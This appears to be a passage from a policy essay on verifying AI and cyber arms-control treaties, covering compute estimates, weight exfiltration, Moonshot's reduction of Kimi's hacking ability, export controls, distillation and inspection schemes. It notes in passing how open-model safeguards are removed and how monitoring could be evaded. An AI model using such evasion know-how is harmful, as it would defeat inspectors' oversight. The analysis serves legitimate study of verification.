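To get from buildings to a chip count, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips go into service four months after sale. Epoch AI also assumed that only about 76 percent of the racks were occupied, the reported rate for the area. This gave about 113,000 chips. Because chips differ in speed, the last step converts the count into H100-equivalents, each equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100. Horinger has about 81,000, and Colossus 2 has about 14 times as many.

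The 90 percent confidence interval for Horinger is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, partly because cooling is an imprecise guide to power. TechSpot reports that such estimates can vary by a factor of two depending on how fast the fans turn. Colossus 2 would be eight times as large as Horinger even if Horinger were at the top of its range. But if a treaty allowed 100,000 H100-equivalents per site, the images could not show whether Horinger complied.

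Satellites are better at showing growth. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, so a rival had about 20 months' warning.

### How small a training site can be

China's draft export controls of October 2026 would restrict models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. If a treaty used the same threshold, the size of the sites its inspectors had to find would depend on how long a violator was willing to wait. A training run takes

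*T* = *C* / (*n* × *p* × *u*)

where *C* is the number of operations, *n* the number of H100-equivalents, *p* the top speed of each, and *u* the share of that speed that training achieves. Epoch AI's figures put *p* at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The table assumes that *u* is one third and that the whole site works on one model.

| H100-equivalents | Example | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
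| 1,000 | | almost 5 years |
| 10,000 | about half of Horinger's first building | about 6 months |
| 81,000 | Horinger in November 2026 | about 3 weeks |
| 1.1 million | Colossus 2 | about 1.5 days |

These times are for 8-bit arithmetic. With the more precise 16-bit kind, they would roughly double.

A government that could wait six months would therefore need only half a building and about 21 megawatts. It would also have plenty of chips to choose from. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its main AI chip by the end of March 2026, of which Horinger had used about 11 percent. The remaining 800,000 or so could supply about 60 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. Many of these chips are probably in other large data centres, but an inspector would have to account for them all.

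Images also can't show what the chips are doing. The fans run whether a company is training a model or answering customers' questions, and Horinger's servers are designed for both. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing capacity without something like a know-your-customer scheme, which requires providers to identify who rents their chips.

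### A terabyte in 13 minutes

Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a model with one trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. If each parameter is one byte, the finished model is a one-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would transfer it in about 13 minutes.

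Developers can store parameters even more compactly. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but Forkast reports that its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, or half a byte per parameter. The file would fit on a portable disk, and the same connection would move it in about 19 minutes.

An owner worried about theft can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. At one megabit a second, copying out K3's file would take about 130 days. This limit doesn't help an inspector, because the owner can lift it or carry the file out on a disk. As with Trenchant's exploits, an inspector who visited before and after the copying would notice no difference.

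### Moonshot's partly disarmed model

In late October 2026, Moonshot introduced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company published the weights in early November on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Before publishing them, Moonshot had tried to make the model worse at hacking.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the model's practice exercises. It removed both but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

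Moonshot then measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained without the removals succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version on 81 percent. The original K3 had succeeded on 33.3 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

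The removals doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model was still very good at hacking. If the attempts were independent, a fifth attempt would raise the released model's success rate above the 90.5 percent measured before the removals. The real gain from extra attempts is probably smaller, because some tasks may be beyond the model however often it tries. The result also suggests that a developer can't easily separate hacking from programming, since most of the hacking ability remained without the security material.

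Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The removals made sense by that standard, but they achieve little if other developers don't show the same restraint. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7 percent in Moonshot's own tests, so an attacker who wanted a model slightly better at hacking could download that instead.

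The rise from 33.3 percent is a bigger problem for a treaty than the cut from 90.5. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the training a model gets after learning from a large mass of general data. K3's weights were already public, so another company with enough chips and suitable exercises could have tried the same thing. It could also take K3.1 Pro and put the security material back.

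### What is left to count after release

Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer control who uses the model or update its safeguards. Forkast notes that users can quickly remove an open model's safeguards and run it on computers with no outside connection. K3's safeguards were weak to begin with; British and American government testers found that they did not stop the model from attempting attacks, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

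Publishing a model makes it much easier to inspect, because any government can download K3.1 Pro and test it without asking Moonshot or China. But nobody knows how many copies exist. If Moonshot deleted its own copy in front of inspectors, all the others would still work, just as other copies of EternalBlue would have if the NSA had deleted its own.

A limit could still apply to the chips that run the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 of them could hold K3's weights, and a few more would provide working memory. No satellite could find a cluster that small. Running thousands of copies at once would take many more chips, which inspectors might find. A treaty might therefore limit mass use of a published model, but not possession of it.

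Negotiators could also make rules about publishing models, such as requiring certain tests first. Such a rule would be fairly easy to check, because a developer can't publish a model in secret. It wouldn't cover models that a government keeps for itself.

### China's exemption for public technology

China's draft list of banned and restricted technology exports covers 23 AI technologies. It would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malware, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to search for vulnerabilities. But it would exempt technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026). Licences to export AI technology by making it open-source would also be nearly automatic.

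Besides models trained with 10²⁶ operations, the draft would restrict those with at least two trillion parameters and those that rank among the world's ten best. Rong points out that K3 is over the parameter limit but would be exempt because its weights are public. ERNIE 5.0, a closed Chinese model that is also over the limit, would be restricted. A company that needed a licence to sell its model to even one foreign customer could therefore remove that requirement by publishing the weights.

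This exemption is reasonable for an export list, since a licensing officer can't take back what foreigners have already downloaded. An arms limit with the same exemption would not cover the models that the largest number of attackers can use. The other thresholds have weaknesses too. A developer can stay under two trillion parameters by building a smaller model, and a model can drop out of the top ten just because other models have improved.

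EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft also distinguishes between transferring technology and providing access to it. A Chinese company needs a licence to install a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners send questions to the model over the internet.

### Learning from the answers

When customers use a model through a service, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the customers see only the answers. But a competitor can send the model many questions, collect the answers and train its own model to answer in the same way, which is called distillation. The imitation may be worse than the original, but the competitor avoids much of the work of finding out how to produce such answers.

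Forkast reports that the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale, covert distillation of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic had earlier made public accusations involving about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Both accusers have rivals to consider, Moonshot for Anthropic and China for the US government, so these accusations need more support before anyone treats them as established. If they are right, they suggest that others can copy a good deal of a model's ability through a service even when its owner tries to control who uses it.

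After an exploit is captured, a patch can soon make it useless against updated computers. When others distill a company's model, the company loses some of its lead, but its own model works as well as before. An inspector would also find the imitation hard to trace, because its file contains entirely different numbers and its hash would not match the original's.

A government that uses a model only for its own attacks gives away much less. Its victims may recover the commands and exploits the model produced, but they can't choose its prompts or see most of its work. The risk of capture therefore applies to the exploits but hardly at all to the model.

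### Whether a model goes stale

A model's weights stay fixed while the software they can be used to attack changes. Vendors patch the flaws the model learned about in training, and its information about particular products becomes outdated. In this respect, a model resembles a stock of exploits.

Unlike an exploit, a model can work on flaws nobody had found when its training ended. In the earlier example, a government had 100 exploits that lasted one year on average, so 37 were left after a year. If the government also had a model that could write 60 or 70 new ones a year, the stock would stay well above half its original size.

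It is uncertain how well the skill carries over to newer flaws. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100 to 39 percent when ExploitBench was rebuilt with them. The newer flaws may just have been harder, and familiarity with the old ones may also have raised the original score. Even a 39 percent success rate would be very useful to an attacker with many targets.

Defenders can make an old model less useful to attackers by first searching their own software for flaws with a better one. Moonshot relies partly on this argument, saying that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models help people check old software that rarely gets a security review. The argument is fair for well-maintained products but much weaker for any hospital or power plant that takes longer than three months to install a patch.

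Better elicitation or more training can also raise a model's score over time. The model's value to an attacker will therefore probably fall as defences improve, but more slowly and less predictably than the value of any exploit it writes.

### Six layers of verification

Most proposals for checking an AI treaty concentrate on chips because training is the most visible stage of a model's life. The most detailed proposal discussed here, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of those chips match what the owner says, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

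They propose six layers, each of which could eventually provide evidence of compliance on its own:

- **Security features in the chips.** The chips keep records of their work, which inspectors can analyse without seeing the model itself.
- **Network taps.** Devices that both sides have vetted intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
- **Sensors.** Power meters and similar instruments show roughly how much computing a site has done. Inspectors repeat parts of the declared work on computers they trust, then check that all the declared work adds up to the measured total.
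- **Whistleblowers.** Employees get a protected way to report violations.
- **Interviews.** Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies.
- **National intelligence.** Each state uses its own spies and intercepted communications.

The sensors partly solve the completeness problem. A government can omit an exploit from its list without leaving a physical trace, but a secret training run in a known data centre uses electricity and chip time. If the meters show 100 units of computing and the declared work adds up to 70, inspectors know that 30 are unaccounted for. The owner could claim that the chips were idle or inefficient, so inspectors would also need a good estimate of how much power the declared work should take.

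Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Chips might contain back doors, for example. The sensors would also have to be manufactured and installed. The layers that depend on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group. Inspectors inside a data centre might also learn secrets unrelated to the treaty.

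Hidden sites may be the hardest part of verification. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures. But an earlier system that focused on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Baker is cautiously optimistic that AI verification could become as manageable as nuclear verification if researchers first develop secure ways to inspect chips and governments build a limited system they can later expand. The nuclear record supports starting with a limited system, because each of the strongest systems grew out of a weaker one.

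### What a limit on computing would miss

Even perfect accounting of chips would measure only what goes into a model. As researchers find better algorithms, a developer needs fewer operations to reach the same ability. If the number halved every year, then after three years a cap of 10²⁶ operations would allow a model that takes 8 × 10²⁶ today. Baker suggests lowering the threshold to keep up, but the parties would have to agree on each change, and every reduction would bring smaller sites and more companies under the treaty.

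Negotiators would also have to decide whose operations count. A company that downloads K3 and trains it further needs chips only for the extra training. If the limit counted only that training, the company could start from a very capable model and stay far below the limit. If the original training counted too, the company could be close to the limit before it did any training of its own. Distillation raises the same question, because the imitator benefits from computing that someone else has done.

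A training threshold also misses the computing a model uses at run time. A government could train a model below the threshold and make up some of the difference by giving it more time and more attempts. This would use more chips, but in small groups and on work that looks like any other customer's.

The chips may also be in another country. A developer can rent them over the internet, and satellite images of a data centre don't reveal who is using it. China's draft list would make it easier for Chinese companies to build and run computing centres abroad. Counting the chips on Chinese territory would then miss part of China's capacity to train models. A treaty could require host countries to report large customers, but it would not bind countries that had not signed, and a developer could divide its work among several providers so that no single order looked large.

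## Twenty-four military technologies compared: do these properties explain the missing treaties?

Cyber capabilities are hard to count and inspect, and no treaty limits them. The difficulty may not explain the missing treaty, though, because governments also refuse limits on weapons they simply want to keep. Comparing many kinds of weapon can help separate these explanations. Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 technologies, from artillery to satellites, chosen to cover every kind of weapon or weapon platform that states have used since the industrial revolution.

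### Two scores for each technology

They scored each technology on distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. The score depends on what the technology looks like, how far military and civilian development overlap, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version. Warships score high because cargo ships don't have heavy guns and armour. Nuclear technology scores low because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it further for a bomb.

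They also scored integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology and how cheaply others can adopt it. Nuclear technology scores low on this too, because it has only a few uses, mostly at isolated sites. An inspector at a nuclear power station therefore learns little about the rest of the country's military, such as its tanks.

Low distinguishability makes violations harder to notice (the detection constraint), and high integration makes inspections reveal more (the disclosure constraint). Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of the two the "dead zone" and expect almost no agreements there. Their 24 technologies make 29 cases because five changed over time and appear twice.

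| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Cases | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, early space technology | Limits in both |
| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many limits, with restricted inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Limits in three |
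| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 | One treaty, without verification |

Cyber weapons are in the dead zone partly because attackers and defenders use the same programs, such as the free network scanner Nmap. Cyber weapons are also widely integrated, since companies in most industries pay for penetration testing, a market worth one to two billion dollars in 2021.

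### Rockets became easier to limit and satellites harder

The best evidence comes from technologies that changed over time, because the same governments dealt with them before and after the change. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had already found the main Soviet space launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launching facilities for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

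By the early 1970s, military missiles and space rockets had become less alike. The armed forces put their missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while space rockets grew larger and still took off from open pads at well-known sites. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts could easily tell them apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections and agreed with the Soviet Union on the two countries' first limits on long-range missiles.

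This success may have had other causes. Spy satellites had improved, and the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear strength, which made a deal more attractive to both sides. Vaynman and Volpe reply that, according to the 1971 estimate, the new clarity came from differences between the rockets, not from better satellites. That is decent evidence that distinguishability helped, but it can't show how much.

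Space technology changed in the opposite direction. In 1966, American analysts thought it would be extremely difficult to hide a programme to put bombs in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such weapons without inspections. During the 1970s, spacecraft became more versatile, and one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Armed forces came to depend on satellites for targeting and navigation, and shipping companies and surveyors started using them too.

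Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned weapons. The Americans replied that the shuttle would never attack a satellite, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check this. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the necessary inspections might reveal too much about American satellites.

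General hostility between the two governments doesn't explain these failures very well, because they signed a missile treaty in June 1979, while the anti-satellite talks were making no progress, and another in 1987. But they may have wanted anti-satellite weapons more than extra missiles, and a government that hopes to keep a weapon has good reason to stress how hard a ban would be to verify.

### What five cases can prove

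The dead zone contains only five cases. The fairest comparison is with the six other cases in which military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, since they differ from the dead zone mainly in integration. Three of those six had agreements, compared with one of the five in the dead zone. If the four agreements had been distributed at random among these eleven cases, the dead zone would have had one or none about 35 percent of the time.

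Even this count depends on what qualifies as an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe include export controls and treat the Wassenaar Arrangement's restrictions on drones as support for their theory, but they don't mention that Wassenaar added hacking tools to its list in 2013. If that addition also counts, two of the five dead-zone technologies have agreements, which is hardly different from three out of six.

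Vaynman and Volpe count only one treaty in the dead zone, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but has no system for verifying the ban. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly kept a large weapons programme. They rate this case as only moderate support for their theory. They suggest that the United States accepted an unverified ban because it had already decided to give up its own biological weapons and assumed that the Soviets saw little use for theirs.

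The scoring is also open to question, because the researchers did it themselves. They gave chemical technology and modern biotechnology identical scores: hard to distinguish, little used by armed forces, and widely used in industry. Yet they put only biotechnology in the dead zone, based on whether military or commercial concerns had mattered more in the treaty debates. This is reasonable as history, but it uses facts about the negotiations to make a classification that is supposed to explain them. If chemical technology were also in the dead zone, the Chemical Weapons Convention, with its intrusive inspections, would be a clear counterexample.

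Perhaps the most serious objection is that states may not have wanted limits. Vaynman and Volpe count the absence of limits on ordinary motor vehicles as strong support for their theory, although they record no attempt to limit these vehicles. They treated the absence of agreements on early rifles as neutral because rifles were not yet useful enough to be worth limiting, and they left semiconductors out of the comparison for a similar reason. By the same standard, motor vehicles should be a neutral case too.

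American and Russian military delegations discussed a ban on cyber weapons in 1996, and Russia later proposed disarmament treaties for cyberspace at the United Nations several times. The United States consistently opposed these proposals. American officials may have worried about verification, or they may have expected to be better at hacking than everyone else. Vaynman and Volpe quote officials who rejected a ban on anti-satellite weapons because of verification, but they cite no such official for cyber weapons.

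The two scores also leave out some of what makes cyber weapons unusual. Trucks and exploits end up in the same group, but an inspector can count trucks, and a truck still works after inspection. So even if the theory is right, it probably understates how hard exploits are to limit.

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that these properties explain why verified limits are missing. None of the five dead-zone technologies has a limit with real verification, and for cyber weapons the problems with declarations and inspections seem serious enough to rule one out even if governments were willing. But states signed an unverified ban on biological weapons despite those problems, so the lack of a similar ban on cyber weapons must be largely political.

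### Where Vaynman and Volpe put AI

AI is not one of the 24 technologies, because the comparison excludes anything that only improves other weapons, but Vaynman and Volpe predicted in 2023 that it would fall into the dead zone. They argued that an inspector would need to see the inner workings of an AI system to know whether it was military, and that states would refuse because they would be using the same methods throughout their armed forces and industries. They suggested regulating what states do with AI instead, but acknowledged that other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

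They went further in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), rejecting the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, at least for general-purpose models. Nuclear inspectors could go almost anywhere in a power station without learning much about a country's military forces, whereas AI inspectors might need to see a company's algorithms, training data and plans for using the model.

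But they argue that governments can partly choose how distinguishable a technology is, as they did when they put missiles into silos. Armed forces could run their AI on separate hardware and isolated networks, or add a cryptographic watermark to it. The chapter proposes that the leading states and companies form a cartel to set such standards and deny military AI technology to outsiders who ignore them. Companies might join to keep their customers. The American chemical industry, for example, faced losses of up to $600 million a year if it stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

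Silos are a less encouraging precedent for watermarks than they seem, because armed forces built them to protect missiles and they helped arms control only by accident. A watermark has no such military use, so a government that wanted to cheat could leave it off, and inspectors would again have to search for undeclared systems. The cartel also depends on large assumptions. According to the chapter, cheating must not bring a big or lasting advantage, and the rules must not expose companies' secrets. The first assumption fails if AI gives whoever is ahead a decisive lead.

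Fujimoto and Benz support AI arms control and want AI researchers to help develop it, but they think it may be too early for binding limits. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures.

### Is counting AI a category error?

A common objection is that AI is too general to limit at all. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) describes AI as an enabling technology with many civilian uses and says a complete ban on its military use is probably infeasible. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take a much harder line in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank.

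They argue that counting and capping AI is a "category error", because AI is not a class of weapons. In their example, one model works on a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design within a single day, and an inspector's inventory would look the same throughout. What states really compete for is computing power, chip factories, engineers and electricity. Dodge and Hochberg add that China would sign a treaty and break it, while American courts would make American companies comply. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing the category-error argument. It is neither better nor worse for that.)

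They accuse both the American and the Chinese AI plans of July 2025 of this error, which is odd because, by their own description, neither plan proposes any ceiling. The example of the model with three jobs is much more convincing. It shows that a treaty can't count "military models" the way New START counted warheads.

The best reply to Dodge and Hochberg is their own policy. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them, which is feasible because a few countries control the supply. If officials can track chips well enough to keep them from a rival, a treaty could count the same chips. Smuggling should also worry supporters of export controls if it makes a treaty hopeless. Dodge and Hochberg themselves mention three men charged with fraud in Singapore over servers containing restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organizations that sought access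 to such chips through cloud services.

They answer that the United States can restrict exports without China's consent, and that even leaky restrictions slow China down, whereas a leaky treaty would mainly slow down whoever obeyed it. This is a fair point, but it is about trust and would apply equally to a missile treaty. So limits on models do involve a category error, but the case against limits on large computing sites depends on how much one expects China to cheat and how much of that cheating inspectors would catch.

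### When better monitoring makes a deal harder

Daley is more sympathetic to AI agreements and starts from a modest one. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it. This would give each side warning without requiring either to stop.

A large training run is fairly easy to notice, but checking its size requires information about chips, network traffic and how busy the machines are. That information also reveals how fast a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and how a leading company organizes its most valuable work. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, and Daley thinks AI can make it self-reinforcing. AI tools help inspectors learn more from the same data, including things they were never supposed to learn. A record of chip use may show how often a company starts new experiments,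 and a rival can store the data and analyse it again when better tools are available. The inspected side therefore shares less, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, and domestic opponents cite every remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

A small calculation shows when this happens. Let each inspection provide *a* units of assurance and give away *s* units of secrets. One government needs at least *A* units of assurance, and the other will give away at most *S* units of secrets. Ignoring fractions of an inspection, a deal is possible only if

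*s*/*a* ≤ *S*/*A*

Suppose two governments need 60 units of assurance (*A*) and can accept revealing at most 40 units of secrets (*S*). If each inspection provides 10 units of assurance and reveals 6 units of secrets, six inspections are enough and reveal 36, so the governments can agree. If better software raises the assurance per inspection to 12 and the secrets revealed to 9, five inspections are enough but reveal 45, so the governments can no longer agree, even though each inspection provides more assurance.

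The formula also provides the strongest reply to Daley, which is that better monitoring hurts only if it increases leaks faster than assurance, and engineers can work on the leaks directly. Daley calls the goal filterability, meaning that inspectors should learn whether the other side is complying without learning the surrounding secrets, and the inspected side should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. Cryptographic methods can in principle confirm a statement about a training run without revealing the rest. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, though Daley warns that this doesn't show the methods would work against a hostile state.

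Rivals also already know a good deal about each other. If the United States knows from satellite images roughly how large a Chinese site is, China loses little by confirming the size. Counting everything an inspector might see as a new disclosure would therefore understate the room for agreement.

A harder problem for Daley's agreement, which no filter can fix, is that one side may not want it. He acknowledges that a country that expects a lasting lead in AI has little reason to warn anyone of its next step.

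### Data centres, weights and services

"AI" covers several things that a treaty might limit, and they don't all belong in the same place.

Vaynman and Volpe score high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely integrated, which would put data centres in the dead zone. This is right for a treaty on military AI, because a large data centre is easy to see but nobody can tell from outside whether the model inside is for an army or a bank. Under a treaty on all very large training runs, whatever their purpose, inspectors would only need to distinguish training from other computing. If companies also did their largest runs at sites they used for nothing else, inspectors would see fewer unrelated secrets, and verification would be more like that for nuclear technology, with intrusive inspections at a limited number of places. At present, many sites train models and serve customers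 on the same chips, so Daley seems about right to place data centres somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology.

The weights are firmly in the dead zone because nothing in the file marks it as military, and the same file may be in use in thousands of offices. The owner can also copy the file, which neither score reflects.

The company that runs a deployed service can see what customers ask for and can sometimes recognize an attack. A foreign inspector who read the same requests would also see the business of law firms, hospitals and ministries, so the service is in the dead zone for foreign inspection too. States could still agree to make their own companies stop attacks through their services. That rule would limit behaviour, and it wouldn't cover a model that a government runs for itself.

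AI may be easiest to limit by treaty when it is inside a conventional weapon. A cruise missile that chooses its own targets still looks like a cruise missile, so inspectors could count the missiles without examining the software. This wouldn't work for a model that breaks into networks, because it isn't housed in a weapon that inspectors could count.
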